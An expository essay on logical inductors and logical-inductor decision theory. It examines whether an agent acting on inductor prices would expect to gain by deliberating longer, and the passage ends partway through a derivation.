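# Would an agent that acts on logical-inductor prices choose to think longer before deciding?

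## What is a logical inductor, and why do its prices improve with thinking?

Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, and to claims about what computer programs will output, and improving them through further computation. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) defined the method and proved that an algorithm for it exists. The algorithm works in rounds called days. Each day it outputs a list of probabilities, which the paper treats as market prices.

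The simplest rule for choosing actions with a logical inductor's prices is logical induction decision theory (LIDT): on day n, the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility at day-n prices. Because the prices tend to improve the longer the algorithm runs, the agent might do well to let it run for a while before choosing, but it is much less clear whether the agent's own prices would recommend the delay. The ordinary theory of rational choice helps little here because it assigns no value to thinking.

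### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing from computing

In standard decision theory, an agent assigns a probability to every statement and a utility to every outcome, then picks the action with the highest expected utility. The probabilities must obey certain laws. For example, if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A.

That law requires the agent to be at least as sure of every theorem, however long its shortest proof, as it is that 1+1=2. Suppose, for example, that φ is the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, and that φ is true. Then φ is a theorem. Every statement implies a theorem, so 1+1=2 implies φ, and the agent can't be less sure of φ than of 1+1=2. Being this sure of every theorem is usually called logical omniscience, and Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of the problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

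We can infer what the law implies for deliberation in a few steps. Suppose the agent knows a program and its input, and considers running the program before choosing an action. The output follows from what the agent already knows, so the agent already gives that output probability 1. Learning something that had probability 1 changes no other probability, so every expected utility stays the same, and so does the best action. Define the value of waiting as the current expected utility of choosing later minus the current expected utility of choosing now. In this case the value is exactly zero, or negative if running the program itself lowers utility.

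Suppose someone has no idea whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even and is offered a dollar for guessing correctly. Their guess is worth about 50 cents. If they first spend a few seconds computing the digit, it is worth the full dollar. They gain 50 cents, less the cost of electricity, without observing anything in the outside world.

Garrabrant and colleagues call this kind of ignorance logical uncertainty and distinguish it from empirical uncertainty. If a known program takes its input from a coin toss you did not see, thinking won't tell you how the coin landed. But you can work out the output of a program that computes the parity of a digit of π by thinking alone. Most practical problems involve both kinds of uncertainty, and the paper deals with the logical kind.

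One way to allow for logical uncertainty is to relax the law about implication so that it applies only after the agent has proved that A implies B. Philosophers have tried versions of this at least since Ian Hacking in 1967. This approach doesn't specify what the probabilities should be before the proof is found, which is the period that matters to anyone deciding whether to keep thinking.

Garrabrant and colleagues start instead from the main argument for the laws of probability. If your probabilities break these laws, a bookmaker can sell you a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that each look fair to you but together lose you money whatever happens. The philosopher Ellery Eells observed in 1990 that the standard form of the argument is too demanding, since a bookmaker who knows one logical fact that you don't can already guarantee you a loss. To fix this, *Logical Induction* limits the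 bookmaker's computing power.

### The market and its traders

For every sentence φ in a formal language, there is a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. On day n, anyone can buy this share from the market or sell it to the market at the price P_n(φ). A price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75%. In the paper's algorithm, only finitely many sentences have a price above zero on any one day.

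The list must be explicit to separate what the reasoner has worked out so far from what it could work out with more effort. Most people know at once that "1+1 is even" is true, but they have to stop and count to check the same claim about a written-out sum of sixteen or seventeen ones.

A deductive process, a program that gradually releases proven sentences, runs alongside the market. D_n is the set of sentences it has released by day n. In the paper's standard example, D_n is the set of all theorems of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that have a proof of at most n characters. Every theorem is eventually released, but one with a long proof may take a very long time.

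The traders are programs too. On day n, a trader can run for a time that grows at most polynomially with n, and then submits a strategy. A strategy is a set of formulas, one for each sentence the trader trades, that use the prices up to and including today's to compute how many shares to buy or sell. A simple strategy compares the prices of φ and "not not φ", which must have the same truth value. Whenever the prices differ, it buys the cheaper sentence and sells the more expensive one, in proportion to the gap.

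The formulas have to be continuous, so that a tiny change in price makes only a tiny change in the order. The construction depends on this. Suppose a sentence is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A share in it pays a dollar if the price is below 50 cents and nothing otherwise. A trader that buys below 50 cents and sells from 50 cents upwards beats the market at every possible price. A continuous trader can't do this, because somewhere between the prices at which it buys and the prices at which it sells, there is a price at which it does neither.

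The definition of beating the market has to work while many sentences still have no proof or refutation. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value a trader's cash and shares in every world that is still plausible on day n. A plausible world is a way of marking sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything in D_n true. A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and all worlds plausible at the time, are bounded below but not above, so that the trader risks a limited amount and has no limit on what it might gain.

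Suppose a market prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. When the deductive process outputs the sentence on day t, the trader has spent at most 50t cents. From that day on, each share is worth a dollar in every plausible world, so the trader gains 50 cents on every further purchase.

A trader can exploit the market even if no particular share ever pays out. Suppose neither of two sentences is provable, but "at least one of these is true" is a theorem. A trader buys ten shares of one at 20 cents and ten of the other at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the theorem is proved, the bundle is worth at least $10 in every remaining world. If the market keeps offering those prices, the trader can repeat the purchase and gain at least $5 each time.

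A market is a logical inductor, relative to a given deductive process, if no trader whose strategies can be computed in polynomial time exploits it. The market can lose money to such traders, as long as each one's winnings stay bounded. This criterion is much weaker than requiring that nobody ever catch the reasoner in a mistake, which is why a computable market can meet it.

### How the algorithm finds its prices

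Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any deductive process, some computable sequence of prices satisfies the logical induction criterion. Their algorithm simulates the traders and uses their orders to set each day's prices.

With a single trader, the algorithm has the trader's strategy for the day and needs prices at which that strategy can't make money. Given any list of prices, we can adjust each sentence's price by adding the number of shares the trader would buy at those prices, or subtracting the number it would sell, and cutting the result off at 0 and 1. Adding shares to dollars is odd, as the paper notes, but it works. The adjusted prices depend continuously on the original ones because the strategy is continuous, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the adjustment leaves some list of prices unchanged.

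If the trader is still buying a sentence at that fixed point, the sentence's price must be $1, so the shares can't gain value. If the trader is still selling, the price must be $0. For example, suppose a trader buys 0.8 − p shares of a sentence when its price is p, which means it sells when p is above 0.8. The adjustment sends any p to p + (0.8 − p), so the fixed point is 0.8, where the trader neither buys nor sells.

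Exact fixed points can involve irrational numbers, so the algorithm searches through lists of rational prices until it finds one at which the trader gains at most 2^(−n) dollars from day n's orders in any world. The trader's total gain over all days is therefore less than a dollar.

The hard part is defending against infinitely many traders. The algorithm lists every polynomial-time trader, bringing in trader number k on day k, and merges them into one trader that the paper calls a trading firm. It can't simply add them together, because one trader with unlimited losses could cancel out everyone else's winnings. So it makes budgeted copies of each trader, one for each whole number of dollars b. The copy with budget b makes the same trades as the original, scaled down on any day when they might overspend what the copy has left. If the original's holdings are ever worth −b dollars or less in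 a plausible world, that copy stops trading for good. In the firm, the copy of trader k with budget b gets weight 2^(−k−b).

The proof that no polynomial-time trader can exploit the market depends on these weights. Suppose one could. Its losses are bounded, so a copy with a large enough budget would exploit the market too. The firm owns a fixed fraction of that copy's profits, and the weights limit the combined losses of all the other copies to $2, so the firm would also make unlimited profits. But the algorithm chose the prices so that the firm never makes more than $1, which is a contradiction.

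The construction also suggests why prices improve with more days, though this is an interpretation of the algorithm, and the formal results rest on the criterion alone. Theorems affect the step that sets prices only through the traders' budgets. When a new theorem comes out, the worlds in which it was false stop being plausible, and every trader's holdings change in value. Copies that bet heavily against the theorem run out of money and stop trading. Copies that bet on it have more to spend, so the algorithm scales their orders down less. Traders with a good record therefore have more influence on the next prices. New traders also join every day, and the old ones get more time to compute.

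The logical induction algorithm does not decide what to think about, which is a limitation for anyone hoping to act on its prices. Leonard Savage asked in 1967 for a version of probability theory that would take the effort of thinking into account. Garrabrant and colleagues list a related requirement, that a reasoner aim its effort at the claims a decision depends on, and say their algorithm does not meet it. An agent that postpones a choice by a day therefore gets another day of general-purpose computation, which may or may not be relevant to the question it cares about.

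### What the prices learn

Nearly all the theorems about logical inductors rest on the same proof idea. If the prices kept missing some pattern forever, we could build a trader that used the pattern to exploit them.

The price of every sentence settles toward a limit. If the price of φ kept falling clearly below some value and then rising clearly above it, a trader could buy low and sell high without end. The limiting prices also obey all the laws of probability: theorems have a limiting price of 1, refutable sentences have a limiting price of 0, and if φ provably implies ψ, then ψ's limiting price is at least as high as φ's. So the limiting prices are those of the logically omniscient reasoner in the ordinary theory, reached only after infinitely many days of thinking.

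You could reach the right answer in the limit by pricing every sentence at zero and raising its price to 1 when its proof appeared. Logical inductors do better, as a result called provability induction shows. It applies to any sequence of theorems φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, … whose nth member can be written down in polynomial time, even if proving it takes vastly longer. For any such sequence, P_n(φ_n), the price of the nth theorem on the nth day, tends to 1.

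For example, a very slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2 even though no general proof of this exists. For each particular n, the sentence "the output on n is 0, 1 or 2" can be proved by running the program, but that might take far more than n days. The price of the nth sentence on day n nevertheless approaches a dollar as n grows. The argument for this uses a trader that buys a share whenever that price drops noticeably below a dollar, waits for the program to finish, collects the dollar, and starts again. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of the earlier ones.

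Prices also come to reflect logical relationships between sentences. For the program above, the prices of "the output on n is 0", "the output on n is 1" and "the output on n is 2" add up to about a dollar by day n, even when nothing yet indicates which of them is right.

Some sequences have no pattern to find. The paper's example is the digits of π at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows too fast for anyone to compute those digits. Let the nth sentence claim that the nth of these digits is a 7. Roughly speaking, a sequence of provable or refutable sentences is pseudorandom with frequency p if no polynomial-time method, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out a part of it where the long-run share of true sentences differs from p. For any such sequence that can be written down quickly, P_n(φ_n), the price of the nth sentence on day n, tends to p. So if the Ackermann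 digits of π are this hard to predict, which nobody has proved, these prices tend to 10%, which is what a sensible person would estimate for a far-off digit.

The 10% price is also temporary. Each claim is either provable or refutable, so its price eventually goes to 1 or 0. An agent betting on such a digit has a reasonable price today and will have a nearly perfect one later, but these theorems describe limits and don't bound how long that takes.

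### Expectations, conditional prices and later days

To choose between actions, the agent needs the expected values of quantities, such as the utility it will get, as well as prices on yes-or-no claims. Garrabrant and colleagues define a logically uncertain variable as a formula that, provably, exactly one number satisfies. Examples are the output of a particular program on a particular input and, if the axioms settle the twin prime conjecture, "1 if the twin prime conjecture is true, 0 otherwise". Logic determines the number, but the inductor may still be very uncertain about it. The paper works with variables between 0 and 1, and one can rescale any bounded utility to fit that range.

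The day-n expectation of such a variable X comes from the prices of n threshold claims:

E_n(X) = (1/n) × [P_n("X > 0") + P_n("X > 1/n") + … + P_n("X > (n−1)/n")]

On day 4, for instance, the thresholds are 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. If the four prices are 1.00, 0.80, 0.40 and 0.10, the expectation is 2.30 divided by 4, or 0.575. This formula always gives a value between 0 and 1. The more familiar formula, which cuts the range into intervals and weights each by its price, can give a total above 1 early on, because the inductor's prices may not yet reflect that X has only one value, and several intervals could have high prices at once. The threshold expectations converge to a limit, as prices do. They also add up as expectations should, with an error that goes to zero along suitable sequences.

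The conditional price of φ given ψ on day n is the usual ratio, P_n(φ and ψ) divided by P_n(ψ), capped at 1. The cap is needed because a young inductor might price "φ and ψ" at 0.12 and ψ alone at 0.01, which would make the conditional probability 1,200%. When ψ has price 0, every φ has a conditional price of 1 by the same convention, so conditional prices carry no information in that case. If you condition a logical inductor on ψ every day, the resulting prices still form a logical inductor, for the theory with ψ added as an axiom.

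Last, we need a deferral function f, which assigns to each day n a later day f(n) and must be computable in time polynomial in f(n). The functions n+1, 2n and even 2^n all qualify. The limit on computing time excludes functions that take so long to compute that day f(n) could arrive before anyone had worked out that it was the chosen day.

A program computes the prices, so its price for φ on day f(n) is already fixed by logic on day n. If the underlying theory is strong enough to express statements about programs, that future price is a logically uncertain variable, and the day-n prices determine an expectation for it. The same holds for the utility an agent would get by choosing on day f(n) according to that day's prices, if its decision problem is a fixed computation. The agent's value of waiting is then its day-n expectation of that utility minus its day-n expectation of the utility from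 choosing on day n. The laws of probability don't require this difference to be zero for such an agent.

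## How does LIDT choose an action, and where could a decision to wait enter?

An LIDT agent is a program that reads the prices of a logical inductor, and the inductor also sets prices on claims about what that program will do. Let A_n be the agent that acts on day n, and let U_n be the utility it receives, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. "A_n = a", the claim that the agent takes action a, is a sentence like any other and has a price. The agent can therefore compute an expected utility for each action, conditional on taking it:

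E_n(U_n | A_n = a) = (1/n) × [P_n("U_n > 0" | "A_n = a") + P_n("U_n > 1/n" | "A_n = a") + … + P_n("U_n > (n−1)/n" | "A_n = a")]

This is the earlier formula for expectations, with conditional prices in place of ordinary ones. LIDT takes the action with the largest result.

Scott Garrabrant's post *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* has a very small example. The agent outputs either 5 or 10, and its utility is a tenth of the number it outputs. Its source code is a single comparison: output 5 if E_n(U_n | A_n = 5) is larger than E_n(U_n | A_n = 10), and otherwise output 10. With accurate conditional expectations, 0.5 and 1, the agent outputs 10. (Garrabrant's point is that the expectation for an action the agent never takes can stay inaccurate.)

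Conditioning on the agent's own action is a little strange, because the agent is a deterministic program with only one possible output. The supposition that it gives any other output is logically false. The inductor can still assign a price to that supposition until its prices reflect what the program does. Garrabrant and colleagues list sensible answers to questions about false suppositions among the things a good reasoner should provide, and they give the example of a deterministic algorithm that considers what would happen if its output were different. They leave it unclear how well logical inductors do this.

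### Where the rule came from

Garrabrant and his coauthors wrote *Logical Induction* at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety. People around MIRI soon began discussing decision rules based on logical inductors, and conditioning on each action was the obvious rule to try. The MIRI researcher Abram Demski posted a comparison of two such rules on 21 October 2017 (GreaterWrong, 2017). Demski wasn't sure who deserved credit for either.

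The rule above, one of the two, is modeled on evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what you would expect if you learned that you had taken it. The other is modeled on causal decision theory, which counts only an action's effects. It conditions on the agent having taken the action as an experiment, more or less at random, so that the agent's usual reasons for the action can't distort the estimate. The name LIDT normally refers to the evidential rule.

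Benson-Tilsen's *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* proposes another way to estimate what an action would lead to. It gives the traders a possible action as an extra input, which produces a separate list of prices for each action. The agent uses an action's list to find that action's expected utility. After the agent acts, the algorithm judges traders by the predictions they made for the action taken. Benson-Tilsen expected this scheme to misjudge some untaken actions too, and offered it as a baseline.

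These researchers mostly asked how an agent should evaluate its actions and took the amount of thinking as given. Benson-Tilsen's *Index of some decision theory posts* collects their work, including notes on notation, open problems and failed attempts, and none of the titles concerns when an agent should stop thinking. The amount of thinking did bother some of them. Demski said that the most he had concrete reason to hope for was a theory of choice under logical uncertainty that was consistent over time and had no parameter for how long to run the inductor.

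### The designer picks the day

In the definition of LIDT, the subscript n identifies the agent, the decision problem it faces and the number of days the inductor has run. A_7 faces problem 7 with seven days of prices, and A_8 is a different agent that faces problem 8 with eight days of prices. So the step from A_7 to A_8 doesn't represent one agent thinking for an extra day.

The MIRI researchers used this setup to study how such agents behave in the long run, for example whether all the later ones output 10. Demski explains in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* that the sequence of problems is not a sequential decision problem, because each agent cares only about its own U_n, not the total over the sequence.

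Under the plain rule, therefore, the designer decides how long the agent thinks. Suppose that on day n the inductor assigns a probability near 1 to the deductive process releasing a proof tomorrow that shows which action is best. A_n will still act today, because "use tomorrow's prices" isn't one of its actions. If the designer instead builds an agent that uses the prices of day 2^n, that agent will run the inductor for all those days, even if the prices had settled by day n.

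To ask whether an agent would choose to wait, we need a problem that it can decide on more than one day. Suppose the agent faces a problem with utility U and can either choose on day n or postpone the choice to day f(n), where f is a deferral function. For simplicity, the agent can postpone only once, so on day f(n) it must act by the plain rule.

There are two natural places to put the option of waiting. It could be an extra action in LIDT's list, which the agent evaluates like any other. Or, before applying LIDT, the agent could compare what the best action is worth now with what it expects the best action to be worth on day f(n). These approaches give different formulas. Both are inferences from the published definitions, not published proposals.

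### A bet on a digit of π

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) uses bets on remote digits of π to illustrate why logical omniscience is an unrealistic assumption. Suppose someone offers an agent a bet on whether a certain remote digit is even or odd. A correct guess pays 1, a wrong guess loses 1.2, and passing pays 0. Guessing at random is therefore worse on average than passing.

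Let p be the price of "the digit is even". Betting on even is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1.2), which is 2.2p − 1.2. Betting on odd is worth 1 − 2.2p by the same reasoning.

| Price of "even" | Bet on even | Bet on odd | Pass | Best choice is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | −0.76 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 1 | −1.20 | 0 | 1 |

The values are symmetric around a price of 0.5, so the best choice is also worth 0.56 at a price of 0.2 and 1 at a price of 0. The agent passes when the price is between about 0.455 and 0.545. Knowing the digit would be worth 1 more than acting at a price of 0.5, but only 0.44 more than acting at a price of 0.8.

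These calculations use the unconditional price of "even", whereas LIDT uses the price conditional on the agent's bet. This substitution is reasonable if the inductor has learned that the bet carries no information about the digit beyond what today's prices contain.

Adding 1.2 to each payoff and dividing by 2.2 puts the payoffs in the range from 0 to 1 that the theorems about expectations require. A correct bet then pays 1, a wrong bet pays 0, and passing pays 6/11, or about 0.545. This doesn't change which choice is best at any price. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, along a suitable sequence of sentences, the expectation of a quantity that is 1 if a sentence is true and 0 if it is false approaches the sentence's price. So on the rescaled payoffs, a bet on even is worth about p and a bet on odd is worth about 1 − p.

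The formula is also coarse in the early days. Passing is worth 0.545, but the formula values it at 0.75 on day 4, even with perfect prices, because 0.545 is above three of that day's four thresholds. An agent with a price of 0.7 on "even" would therefore pass on day 4, although betting is worth 0.34 more than passing in the original units. By day 100 the formula values passing at 0.55, and the error is too small to matter in most cases.

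### Waiting as one more action

If waiting is an action, the agent evaluates it with the same formula as the others:

E_n(U | the agent waits)

The conditional estimate is the agent's expected utility given that it waits. The agent waits if this estimate is higher than the expected utility of betting on even, betting on odd or passing today.

The way a trader can bet on the estimate shows what it depends on. Suppose the price of "the agent waits" is 0.40 and the price of "the agent waits and U > 0.5" is 0.30, so the conditional price of "U > 0.5" is 0.75. A trader who thinks this is too low buys one share of "the agent waits and U > 0.5" for 0.30 and sells three quarters of a share of "the agent waits" for 0.30. If the agent doesn't wait, the shares are worthless and the trader breaks even. If it waits and gets more than 0.5, the trader gains 0.25. If it waits and gets 0.5 or less, the trader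 loses 0.75.

So the traders' profits depend on what happens when agents wait. Suppose earlier agents in the sequence had similar bets on other digits and some of them waited. Once the deductive process has released the results, traders who predicted them well have more money and move the conditional prices for the next agent. The traders don't need a theory of how thinking improves the prices. They could rely on the pattern that waiting has usually led to a payoff of 1.

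The conditional estimate also includes the other effects of waiting. If the bookmaker withdraws the offer at midnight, agents who wait end up with 0, and the estimate should come to reflect that. If each postponement reduces the payoff by 0.1, the estimate should be 0.1 lower. The agent may also use its later prices badly, and the record would include the results of that too.

The estimate depends on a record of similar agents waiting. If no such agent has ever waited, a trader that bets on a wrong value for waiting breaks even every time, so nothing corrects the price.

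### Waiting as a forecast of later prices

The alternative is to skip the record and ask what the best action will look like on day f(n). Let B be the largest of the expected utilities that the day-f(n) prices will give to the available actions:

B = the maximum over actions a of E_f(n)(U | the agent takes a)

Like any single future price, B is a logically uncertain variable, so the day-n prices give it an expected value, E_n(B), before the agent does the extra thinking. This is the forecast estimate. The agent waits if E_n(B) is larger than the highest of today's expected utilities.

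This calculation can be easy for the bet. Suppose today's price of "even" is 0.5 and the inductor is certain that the digit will have been computed by day f(n). The price on that day will then be very close to 0 or 1, and the best bet will be worth about 1 either way. The forecast estimate is therefore about 1 in the original units, against 0 for choosing now. If there is only a 90% chance that the computation finishes, and the price otherwise stays at 0.5, the estimate is 0.9. If the extra days will only move the price to 0.8 or 0.2, the estimate is 0.56.

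In each of these cases, the agent needs a forecast of how far the price will move, but it doesn't need any idea of whether the digit is even. The forecast may depend on things like how long the digit takes to compute and how fast the inductor has learned similar facts. The agent could get this forecast by watching the prices of other sentences, even if it has never waited in a decision like this one.

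The forecast estimate requires claims about the inductor's later prices to be short enough to trade. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* points out that sentences about a much later day can be so long that an early market doesn't trade them yet. The short formula for f(n) helps here because a sentence can refer to "day f(n)" without writing out the number.

### Where the two estimates come apart

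The forecast estimate assumes that waiting changes only the prices. With the midnight deadline or the 0.1 fee, the calculation of B above still gives 1 when the digit will be settled, because it includes neither the deadline nor the fee. To account for them, the designer would have to define U on day f(n) as the utility of choosing on that day, and the inductor would have to have learned what the delay changes. The simple version is correct only under independent payoffs, meaning that each action has the same payoff whenever the agent takes it and however long the agent thought first. The bet on π satisfies this condition if the offer stays open and thinking is free.

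B is also an estimate of a payoff, made on day f(n), whereas the value of waiting depends on the payoff the agent will actually get. The estimate can replace the actual payoff if today's prices imply that it will be accurate on average. But the highest of several uncertain estimates tends to be too high, because an action is more likely to rank first if the agent has overestimated its payoff.

Demski deals with a similar problem in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. The agent there chooses from a growing list of programs, each of which turns later prices into an action. If the chosen program were predictably worse than its price suggested, a trader could profit by betting that all the programs priced near the top were overpriced, without knowing which one would be chosen. This should remove a steady bias, provided the list grows slowly enough for a trader to make these bets in time.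 Demski says it seems quite likely that some rate of growth works, but doesn't work out which.

The same argument probably applies to waiting. If the agent always has the same three choices, traders can learn how inflated the highest estimate tends to be. This is harder to learn if the agent can also pick its day, because "wait until day 10", "wait until day 11" and so on are separate options, and the list grows with every later day the agent considers. An agent that picked the highest forecast from a long list could end up waiting for a day that looked best mainly because its price was wrong.

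## Does the agent expect to do better by deciding later?

When the uncertainty is about the outside world, an agent that can look at free evidence before choosing never expects to do worse by looking. I. J. Good published a proof of this in 1967. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, also credits Leonard Savage, who proved it in 1954. Frank Ramsey, who died in 1930, left another proof in a note that was published as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990).

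Good's proof doesn't cover an agent that thinks longer instead of looking at evidence. But Garrabrant and colleagues proved several theorems about how a logical inductor's current prices relate to its later ones, and these are enough to rebuild most of the argument.

### Good's theorem

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, hides it, and offers you the same terms as the bet on π: a correct guess pays 1, a wrong guess loses 1.2, and passing pays 0. Passing is best, since guessing has an expected value of −0.10. Now suppose a friend saw the coin and will tell you how it landed, but gets it wrong one time in five. Whichever side your friend names, your probability for it rises to 0.8, and guessing it is worth 0.56. So listening first is worth 0.56, and choosing now is worth 0.

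For the general proof, let e_1, e_2, … be the possible results of looking. P(e_k) is your probability of getting e_k, and EU(a | e_k) is the expected utility of action a once you have seen e_k.

Choosing now is worth: the maximum over actions a of Σ_k P(e_k) × EU(a | e_k)

Looking first is worth: Σ_k P(e_k) × (the maximum over actions a of EU(a | e_k))

The formula for choosing now uses the fact that an action's expected utility today is the average of its expected utilities after each possible result. Choosing now commits you to one action whatever the result would have been, while looking first lets you take the best action for each result, which is always at least as good. So looking first is never worth less than choosing now, and it is worth more if some result you consider possible would make another action better than your current favorite.

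The proof assumes that your later probabilities are today's probabilities conditional on the result, and that you take the best action according to those later probabilities. It also assumes that looking is free and doesn't change any action's payoff, and that your choice doesn't affect, or carry information about, the facts that the payoffs depend on. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, writes that without such qualifications the conclusion is "clearly false".

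A logical inductor doesn't satisfy the assumption about later probabilities. Its prices change because the deductive process releases theorems, traders win and lose money, and new traders join. These changes don't come with a list of possible results and a probability for each. Graves showed that Good's conclusion also holds for Jeffrey's rule, a way of updating on evidence that makes a claim more likely without settling it. But Jeffrey's rule leaves probabilities conditional on the claim unchanged, and an inductor may revise those too as it learns how two sentences are related.

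However, the proof needs only part of the usual updating rule. Within the cases where the agent would end up choosing an action, today's expectation of that action must match today's expectation of its later expectation.

### How today's prices relate to later ones

Garrabrant and colleagues prove the plain version of this match as Theorem 4.12.1, Expected Future Expectations. Let f be a deferral function, and let X_1, X_2, … be logically uncertain variables between 0 and 1 that a program can write down in polynomial time. Then

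E_n(X_n) ≈ E_n(E_f(n)(X_n))

where ≈ means that the difference between the two sides goes to zero as n grows. The right-hand side is today's expectation of what the expectation will be on day f(n).

Suppose that today's expectation of X_n is at least 0.05 below today's expectation of its expected value on day f(n), and that this keeps happening for new values of n. A trader could buy X_n and sell a contract that pays the market's expectation of X_n on day f(n). On that day, X_n and the contract have about the same price, so the trader can close both positions and keep about 0.05. Repeating this would exploit the market, so the gaps must eventually shrink.

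The published proof has a similar structure. An inductor's prices for claims about its own current prices become accurate, a property the paper calls introspection. The expected difference between X_n and the contract is therefore close to zero on day f(n). Another theorem, about how current prices predict later ones, then implies that the expected difference was already close to zero on day n.

Theorem 4.12.2, No Expected Net Update, is the same result for the price of a sentence:

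P_n(φ_n) ≈ E_n(P_f(n)(φ_n))

For example, if today's prices imply that tomorrow's price of "the digit is even" will be 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability, then today's price should be about 0.5. If the chances were 70% for 0.8 and 30% for 0.2, today's price should be about 0.62.

The agent expects to do better by waiting, even though it doesn't expect the price to go up or down on average, because it can choose its bet after the price moves. If the price of "even" rises to 0.8, the agent bets on even, and if it falls to 0.2, the agent bets on odd. Either bet is then worth 0.56, so waiting is worth 0.56, while acting now is worth 0.

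At price p, the best choice is worth the largest of 2.2p − 1.2, 1 − 2.2p and 0. The graph of this function is a V with a flat bottom, so the function's average over two prices is never less than its value at the average price.

This calculation assumes that the agent will be right to act on a price of 0.8 tomorrow. Suppose instead that sentences priced at 0.8 tomorrow were true only half the time, and so were sentences priced at 0.2. The errors would cancel on average, so No Expected Net Update could still hold. But the agent would win only half its bets and lose 0.10 on average.

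### Trusting the later price in the cases where it matters

Theorem 4.12.3, No Expected Net Update under Conditionals, deals with this problem:

E_n(X_n × w_f(n)) ≈ E_n(E_f(n)(X_n) × w_f(n))

Here w_f(n) is a weight between 0 and 1, computed from the prices up to day f(n) by the kind of continuous formula that traders use. It can be near 1 for some values of the later prices and near 0 for others.

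Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which X_n is the value of a bundle of goods, and the weight picks out the cases where the later expectation is above 70 cents. By the theorem, today's expectation of the bundle's value in those cases matches today's expectation of the later estimate in those cases. In the bet, the weight could pick out the cases where tomorrow's price is near 0.8. If today's prices implied that only half of those sentences would be true, the two sides of the formula would differ, so this can't keep happening.

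Theorem 4.12.4, Self-Trust, is a consequence for single sentences. It uses a soft threshold, Ind(x > p), which is 0 when x is at most p, rises in a straight line to 1 as x goes from p to p + δ, and stays at 1 after that. Let 1(φ) be the quantity that is 1 if φ is true and 0 if it's false. Then

E_n(1(φ_n) × Ind(P_f(n)(φ_n) > p)) ≳ p × E_n(Ind(P_f(n)(φ_n) > p))

where ≳ means "is at least, up to an error that goes to zero". So, roughly speaking, if you condition today's prices on a later price above 95%, you get a probability of at least 95%. This holds even if today's price is low.

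We can also read Self-Trust as a result about a very simple decision. Subtract the right-hand side from both sides:

E_n((1(φ_n) − p) × Ind(P_f(n)(φ_n) > p)) ≳ 0

Suppose a ticket costs p and pays 1 if φ_n is true. The left-hand side is the expected profit from waiting until day f(n) and buying the ticket only if the price of φ_n is then above p, or buying part of it if the price is just above p. So by today's prices, this plan is never noticeably worse than buying nothing. This reading is an inference, since the paper doesn't apply the theorem to when to buy.

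### The argument for waiting

The following derivation combines published theorems to extend this to any fixed, finite list of actions. The extension is an inference and does not appear in the logical induction paper.

Let X^a be the payoff of action a, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. (X^a depends on n, but the notation omits the subscript.) Assume independent payoffs, so that X^a is the same whether the agent acts on day n or day f(n). Acting now is worth the largest of today's expectations E_n(X^a).

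On day f(n), the agent has a new expectation for each action, E_f(n)(X^a), and B is the largest of them. For a reason that will come up below, the agent in this derivation doesn't simply take the action that reaches B. It gives each action a score,

score of a = max(0, E_f(n)(X^a) − B + δ)

where δ is a small tolerance. The action's weight, w^a, is its score divided by the total of all the scores. The best action scores δ, so the total is never zero. An action that is more than δ worse than the best one gets no weight. The weights add up to 1, and they change continuously with the prices.

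The agent splits its stake among the actions in these proportions. If it can't split its stake, it can draw an action at random, using the weights as probabilities. In the rescaled bet on π with δ = 0.05, the agent puts its whole stake on even at a price of 0.8. At a price of 0.56, betting on even is worth 0.56 and passing is worth 0.545, so the agent puts about 59% of its stake on even and holds back the rest. It gives up about 0.006 by not betting everything on even.

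The payoff from waiting is V = Σ_a w^a × X^a. We want today's expectation of V.

We start by replacing the payoffs with their later expectations. Theorem 4.12.3 applies to each action, with the action's own weight as the filter:

E_n(w^a × X^a) ≈ E_n(w^a × E_f(n)(X^a))

Expectations add up along suitable sequences, so we can sum over the actions:

E_n(V) ≈ E_n(Σ_a w^a × E_f(n)(X^a))

The next step is a lower bound on the sum inside the brackets. All the weight is on actions within δ of the best, so the sum is at least B − δ. B is the largest expectation on that day, so the sum is also at least E_f(n)(X^b) − δ for every single action b. This inequality is provable by arithmetic, and the inductor's expectations come to respect provable inequalities. So

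E_n(V) ≳ E_n(E_f(n)(X^b)) − δ

Finally, Theorem 4.12.1 turns the expected later expectation back into today's:

E_n(V) ≳ E_n(X^b) − δ

This holds for every action b, including the one that looks best today. The designer can make δ shrink toward zero as n grows. So by today's prices, waiting is worth at least as much as acting now, up to an error that goes to zero.

The weighted sum inside the brackets lies between B − δ and B, so the derivation also shows that E_n(V) ≈ E_n(B) as δ shrinks. E_n(B) is the forecast estimate, and the concern about it was that the highest of several estimates tends to be too high. But choosing the highest estimate filters cases by later prices, at least approximately given the tolerance. By Theorem 4.12.3, today's prices don't imply any lasting bias in the cases that such a filter picks out. For a short, fixed list of actions, the forecast estimate is therefore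 sound in the long run.

### When the gain is more than zero

"At least as much" would be a weak result if waiting were usually worth exactly the same as acting now. Let a* be the action that looks best today. Theorem 4.12.1 lets us write today's value of a* as the expectation of its later value, and waiting is worth about E_n(B). So

value of waiting ≈ E_n(B − E_f(n)(X^a*))

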